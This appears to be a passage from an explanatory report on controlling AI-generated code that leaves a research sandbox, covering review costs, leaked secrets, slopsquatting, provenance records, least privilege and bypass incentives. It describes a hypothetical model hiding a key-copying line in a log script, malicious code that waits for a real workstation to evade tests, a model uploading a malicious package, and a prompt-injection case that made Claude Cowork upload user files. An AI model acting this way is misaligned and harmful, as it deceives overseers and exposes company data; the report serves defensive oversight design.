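The earlier invented example had 10,000 script transfers a day, 500 of which had access to something sensitive. If a second reviewer needed 20 minutes per script, checking all of them would take about 417 full-time people, while checking only those 500 would take about 21.

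A second check is also likely to help most on the sensitive scripts. Suppose that one harmful script appears every ten days, each reviewer misses 30% of harmful scripts, the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 20 minutes of a reviewer's time costs $50. A second check on a randomly chosen script would then prevent harm about once in 950,000 times, so it would be worth its cost only if a harmful script did at least $48 million of damage. If all the harmful scripts are among the 500 sensitive ones, that threshold falls to about $2.4 million. The theft of a leading model's weights could well cost more than that, but the loss of a month's training logs might not. These estimates leave out the benefit of catching ordinary bugs and the cost of the researcher's waiting time.

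Waiting may be the bigger problem in practice. A 20-minute review can hold up an analysis for half a day if the reviewer is busy, and a researcher who needs several versions of a script would have to ask again after each change. Some researchers would start sharing approvals or run the code somewhere the rule doesn't apply.

Checking everything could also make the important checks worse. ISMP advises against double-checking every high-risk medicine, and considers a few well-placed checks much more effective than too many. A reviewer who approves dozens of harmless plotting scripts a day will probably read the one with access to model weights no more carefully. Most scripts would be safer in a second sandbox, because its protection doesn't depend on a reviewer's alertness or approval.

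## Reviewing, tracing and releasing generated code

A second reviewer's approval helps only if the code they approved is the code that runs. Software companies already have ways to ensure this, because they need to know what is in their products and who approved it. These methods can make transfers much easier to control and investigate, but they cannot show that a program is harmless.

### What code review is for

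Code review began as a way to find mistakes. Michael Fagan formalised it at IBM in 1976 as a staged inspection, with planning, preparation, a meeting and follow-up. In the less formal modern version, a colleague reads a proposed change in a web tool and leaves comments. Finding defects was still the main motive for review in a survey of 165 managers and 873 programmers at Microsoft, according to *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025). *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists other benefits, such as spreading knowledge of the code and keeping team members aware of each other's work.

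Code reviews may be better at improving style and helping a team understand its code than at catching serious bugs. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research at Microsoft in which most review comments concerned style, small improvements or the author's intent. Another Microsoft study concluded that reviews rarely catch deep errors of logic. Reviews can still be worthwhile, because a team that understands its code can repair it more easily.

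Looking for deliberate harm differs from looking for ordinary mistakes. A mistake often conflicts with something the reviewer can check, such as a test result or the author's description, and the author usually wants the reviewer to find it. Harmful code may have no such conflict. If the log script copied a cloud key while drawing a correct chart, the reviewer would have to ask why a plotting script opens the file containing the key, and a comment in the code might already give an innocent reason. Tests may also miss harmful code. Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) showed in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* that coding agents' bug fixes can pass every test and still contain vulnerable code.

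SLSA is an industry specification for protecting software between its authors and its users. Its list of threats includes malicious changes that look benign, which it calls "bugdoors", and reviewers who approve changes without reading them. It marks both as "not currently addressed".

### Leaked secrets and hurried reviews in real projects

Leaked secrets, which are passwords and keys left in code, are easier to count than hidden backdoors. Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, examined 4,022 pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. They concentrated on high-risk files, such as build settings and scripts, and used two language models to flag suspicious lines. Of 272 apparent secrets, 74 were genuine. Existing checks missed 60 of these (81.1%) before the projects merged the code. Human collaborators had introduced 50 of the 74 (67.6%), and agents the other 24.

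With only 74 secrets in the sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 88%. Some of the 60 secrets counted as missed may also have been noticed, because a chart by Sakib and colleagues labels them "Silently Removed", and people may have taken some out without comment. All 14 recorded warnings came from automated tools, which isn't encouraging but doesn't prove that no human reviewer noticed a secret.

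The study does not compare how much code people and agents each wrote, so it does not show that people leak secrets more readily. Other counts conflict. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found an apparent hard-coded credential in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's, but in 3.3% of Claude Code's. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets, reports leaks in 3.2% of public commits (saved changes) that Claude Code assisted, against 1.5% of all public commits. It cautions against blaming Claude Code for the difference.

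Whichever count is right, checking only the model-written lines would have missed most of the secrets in Sakib and colleagues' sample. The researcher with the log script could easily add a secret, for example by pasting in a cloud key to make the script run on the workstation.

Many reviewers also report that they do not fully understand the code they approve. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for that profession. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed tests.

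Understanding the intent of code is enough for some reviews, but these reviewers might miss a detail such as a line that copies a key. In the same survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. The sponsor benefits if readers conclude that human reviewers can't cope, so an independent survey would be useful. The figures are also people's accounts of their own workplaces, not measurements of what they catch in review.

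Reviewers do stop some bad changes. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran an automatic scanner over 675 pull requests from agents and found that 104 (15.4%) introduced at least one possible security flaw. The worst of these had 109 alerts, and the project that received it rejected it. A harmful log script would probably contain only one or two bad lines, so it would not stand out this way.

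### A controlled release of the log script

Suppose the company gives the researcher a release tool for moving scripts out of the sandbox. The tool takes each script through five steps.

When the researcher asks for the script, the sandbox labels it as model-written and records which session it came from and the file's hash. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's exact contents, so changing even one character produces a different hash. Comparing hashes reveals any later change to the file, and the record lets an investigator trace a suspicious program on the workstation back to the conversation that produced it.

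The record does not indicate whether the code is safe. The company also cannot use it to trace thirty lines that a researcher pastes into a notebook, because those lines have a different hash. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) suggests combining such records with clone detection, which searches for similar code, to find copies that developers have edited. This will still miss some copies, so the company should not assume that unlabelled code came from a person.

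**The packages that generated code needs are worth checking**, because models sometimes name packages that do not exist. An attacker can register an invented name on a public registry, put malware in the package and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models from four companies on about 40,000 programming questions each and checked every package name against the live registries. Invented names made up 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, and 2.2% to 3.4% of all responses contained at least one.

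All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one might reach several companies' users. However, people registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1%) within roughly six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them. The tests used models from April 2026 or earlier, without web search, so an agent that can look up a package may do better.

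The log script has already run in a sandbox with no internet connection, so the libraries it used there must exist. But the workstation may be missing one of them. In Python, the name in the code can differ from the name of the package to install. For example, a script that imports "yaml" needs the package PyYAML. A researcher who guesses the package name, or asks the model for it, could install the wrong package.

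Installing only packages and versions that the company has approved is safer than just checking that a package exists, because a slopsquatting attacker will have created the package. A rule against installing packages less than a week old would also have blocked the malicious one that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, which stayed there for about an hour. Neither rule catches harmful lines in the script itself, and an approved package may still contain malware that nobody has found.

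The release tool runs the script in a second sandbox, on a copy of last month's logs and with a fake cloud key in place of a real one. This would reveal whether the script deletes the logs during clean-up, tries to open the key or connects to an outside address. The tool should check for these effects itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to verify the workspace, not the agent's confidence.

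A test misses anything the script does not do during the test. A malicious script could wait for a certain date or for signs of a real workstation before doing harm, and an innocent one might fail only on a rare log format. If the second sandbox can process the full logs, the script never needs to reach the workstation.

**Approval should match the script's access.** Whether a second person must review the script depends on its privileges. The reviewer may notice that the script's purpose makes no sense, which an automatic test cannot judge, but may also miss a well-hidden line or approve the script without reading it.

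SLSA's rules for two-party review close some simpler loopholes. An approval covers only the final version, so a later edit requires another review. It also applies in only one context, so permission to run the log script once would not extend to a nightly job. SLSA's documentation also warns against exceptions, giving the example of a malicious program disguised as a documentation file to avoid a two-person rule. A company that bases approval on what a script can access avoids that trick, because renaming the script would not change its access.

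If the reviewer objects to a line, someone also has to check the fix. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a useful comment may lead to an incomplete fix, and that a later change may undo a good one.

**The approved script runs with short-lived credentials and restricted egress.** The storage system gives it a credential that can only read the training logs and expires after an hour. The network lets it contact only the log storage. These limits work even if every earlier step missed a harmful line. They do not prevent misuse of the permitted access, so the script could still produce a misleading chart or hide some log data in the image.

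Permitted addresses need particular care. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's servers because it cannot function without them. An outside researcher showed that a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could make Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. The network filter let the traffic through because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic then added a check that accepts only requests with the session's own token.

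Lists of forbidden actions are weaker still. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites tests of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of evasion.

When the run ends, the tool stores in one place the script's hash, its session, the approvals and the addresses the script contacted. An investigator then does not have to match the model's transcript to the workstation's logs by hand.

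### Signed provenance, reproducible builds and binary authorisation

The release tool's records are a form of provenance, a verifiable record of what produced an artefact and from which inputs, and of who approved it. A digital signature makes the record verifiable by letting other people check which system issued it and whether anyone has changed it. An ordinary text note would not be verifiable, because anyone with access to the file could alter it.

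SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of trust for such records. Its levels for builds, which turn source code into a finished package, depend on how hard a record is to forge.

| Build level | Requirement | How hard the record is to forge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There may be no record |
| 1 | A record of how someone built the package | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Requires a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
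| 3 | A hardened service keeps builds apart and its signing keys out of their reach | Beyond most attackers |

Before installing a package, a computer can check the signature and compare the record with the expected values. For example, it could reject a package labelled as the team's log tool that came from a private copy of the code. In November 2025, SLSA (2025) released version 1.2, which added a separate track for how people write, review and manage source code.

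SLSA does not trace provenance back beyond the source code, so a record can meet its requirements without mentioning a model. The company would have to add that information itself. The specification lets organisations attach their own properties to a version of the code, and one of these could indicate that a model wrote it and that the session is on file.

A reproducible build gives the same output, bit for bit, each time it is run with the same inputs. If two independent services build the log tool and get different packages, something has gone wrong in at least one of them. Comparing the packages could expose tampering during a build, as in the attack on SolarWinds, a software company whose build system inserted malicious code after an intruder altered it. Thompson's altered compiler is a related case. But if the harmful line is in the source, both packages will contain it and still match.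 SLSA's documentation also warns that services running the same software could share a vulnerability, and that some builds are hard to make reproducible.

Records are useful only if something checks them. Google checks them with Binary Authorization for Borg, which controls what may run on Borg, the system that runs its services. Someone first reviews and approves a change to the central code repository, then the central build system builds the package in a secure sandbox and records its origin (Google, 2019). When someone tries to deploy the package, Binary Authorization rejects it if the record is missing, if the package did not follow the required process, or if it does not match the job's policy. According to documentation that Google last updated in May 2024, the check applies to all services on Borg and is meant to reduce insider risk. Google explains elsewhere that it covers configuration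 as well as software, which matters because a changed setting can widen a program's access.

On a system like this, the log script could not run as a nightly job without review. Python is already an approved program on the researcher's workstation, so the storage system would have to do the checking there. It could release the full logs only to a job with a valid record, so a script the researcher started by hand would get nothing.

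### Why a valid record does not make code safe

Provenance records can prove where code came from and who approved it, but not that it is harmless. If a model hid a harmful line in the log script and both reviewers missed it, the hash would still match, the signature would be valid, and both approvals would be genuine. The records might even make colleagues more willing to run the script.

SLSA's documentation says that its controls cannot directly stop a producer who intends harm, and suggests relying instead on factors such as the producer's legal and reputational incentives. That is reasonable when the producer is a company, but it is hard to see an equivalent for a model.

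Proofs offer more assurance than a record of where code came from, because they concern what the program does. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built software with machine-checked proofs, without anyone having to review the code. The paper warns that agents can just as easily produce "convincing evidence for incorrect software", and identifies the specifications and the tools that enforce them as the weaker link.

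Provenance records are most valuable after someone discovers a problem. If an investigator finds that the log script copied a key, the company can look up everyone who ran a file with the same hash, cancel the credentials the script could have reached and inspect other scripts from the same session. Without records, the company might have to search every workstation, and could not be sure it had found every copy. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* proposes a public system for reporting flaws by model version and type of request, since a model may repeat a flaw in many projects when asked for similar code.

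### Human review, AI review and restricted privileges

The case for human review is strongest when the reviewer knows something that is not in the code. A colleague may know that the team already has a log tool, that this script has no reason to open a credentials folder, or that the researcher is rushing to meet a deadline. People also do not share a model's training, so they may easily see a flaw that several models overlook. Monperrus, who wants agents to replace most human review, concedes that a person who is unsure will typically say so, while a model may silently approve. The main weakness of human reviewers is inattention, as the experiments on reviewers showed, and there are too few people to read everything closely.

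Monperrus makes the strongest case for AI review, arguing that an agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history, apply the same scrutiny at any hour, then write and test a fix. On this view, human review of agents' code gives only an appearance of assurance, because people approve plausible code when examining it properly would take too long. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has already overtaken human review in repositories that adopted coding agents.

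This is persuasive for ordinary bugs, and an AI reviewer could read every script that leaves a sandbox, including those no person would have time to read. It is less persuasive for deliberate harm, because Monperrus presents no new experiment and much of the evidence concerns common defects and benchmark tasks. Monperrus also acknowledges that a model may overlook the flaws that models in its family tend to write, and recommends several independent reviewers, potentially based on different models. Under this proposal, people would still approve high-risk changes, which would include a script with access to model weights.

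Restricting privileges limits the damage from a harmful script even when nobody notices that it is harmful. An AI reviewer that caught 99% of harmful scripts would still miss one in a hundred, and without restrictions that script could use everything on the researcher's workstation. Least privilege fails when the task needs dangerous access or when someone sets the limits incorrectly. Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes the policy's author is honest and does not address errors in writing the policy.

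For the log script, restricting access should come first because it limits the damage the script can do. AI review takes little enough effort to apply to every script, while human review is most useful for the few with dangerous access.

### Whether friction drives people around the process

The main objection to a controlled release is that people will avoid it. A researcher who expects to fill in a form and wait for a colleague may instead paste thirty lines into a notebook, which takes a few seconds. The company's records would then look thorough but omit the transfers it most needs to know about.

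No published study appears to measure how often staff at AI companies bypass a release process, but evidence from related settings supports the concern. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse involving 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely have to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security advice, states in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers let agents act automatically with the developer's full permissions.

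Security standards also make allowances for the friction that review adds. An earlier draft of SLSA did not require a new review when someone changed code after approval, because the loss of productivity was considered too great. Version 1.2 requires the new review at its highest source level, but its documentation still warns that adding friction to deter colluding reviewers has diminishing returns.

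However, more security can sometimes reduce friction. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could work inside the sandbox without asking. A release process could likewise require less approval for scripts with less access.

For the log script, the recorded route could be a button marked "Run on full logs" beside the chart in the sandbox. Clicking it would record the hash and session, check the packages and start the script in a second sandbox with read-only access to the logs. The researcher wouldn't need to fill in a form or wait for a reviewer, because the script could do little harm. This would be quicker than downloading the file, installing its packages and finding the right credentials.

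Notebooks need similar treatment, since people will keep pasting code into them. The company could run notebooks in a confined environment that already has the logs and the common packages. Pasted code would then have only the notebook's limited access, even if nobody recorded where it came from. A researcher who needed more access could request a credential for a particular script, and the system would choose a reviewer for the request based on what the credential can reach. This would also help reviewers know which changes need closer scrutiny, since 68% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said reviewers do not consistently know this.

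The unrecorded route should also become less useful. If workstations no longer hold long-lived credentials for the full logs, a script that someone copies informally will not be able to open those logs. Some urgent work will need an exception, which can expire automatically after a day and leave a record. The company can judge whether the design works by comparing how often people open the logs through the release tool and through exceptions. A rise in exceptions would suggest that the tool is too slow or lacks something researchers need.

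A single release tool would be an attractive target, because a flaw in it could affect every script that passes through. SLSA's guidance accepts this trade-off and recommends securing a few shared systems thoroughly instead of trusting many separate ones. Anthropic's experience with Claude Cowork suggests looking for flaws in custom-built components first. The virtual machine and other established components held up, but the network filter that Anthropic had built itself failed.
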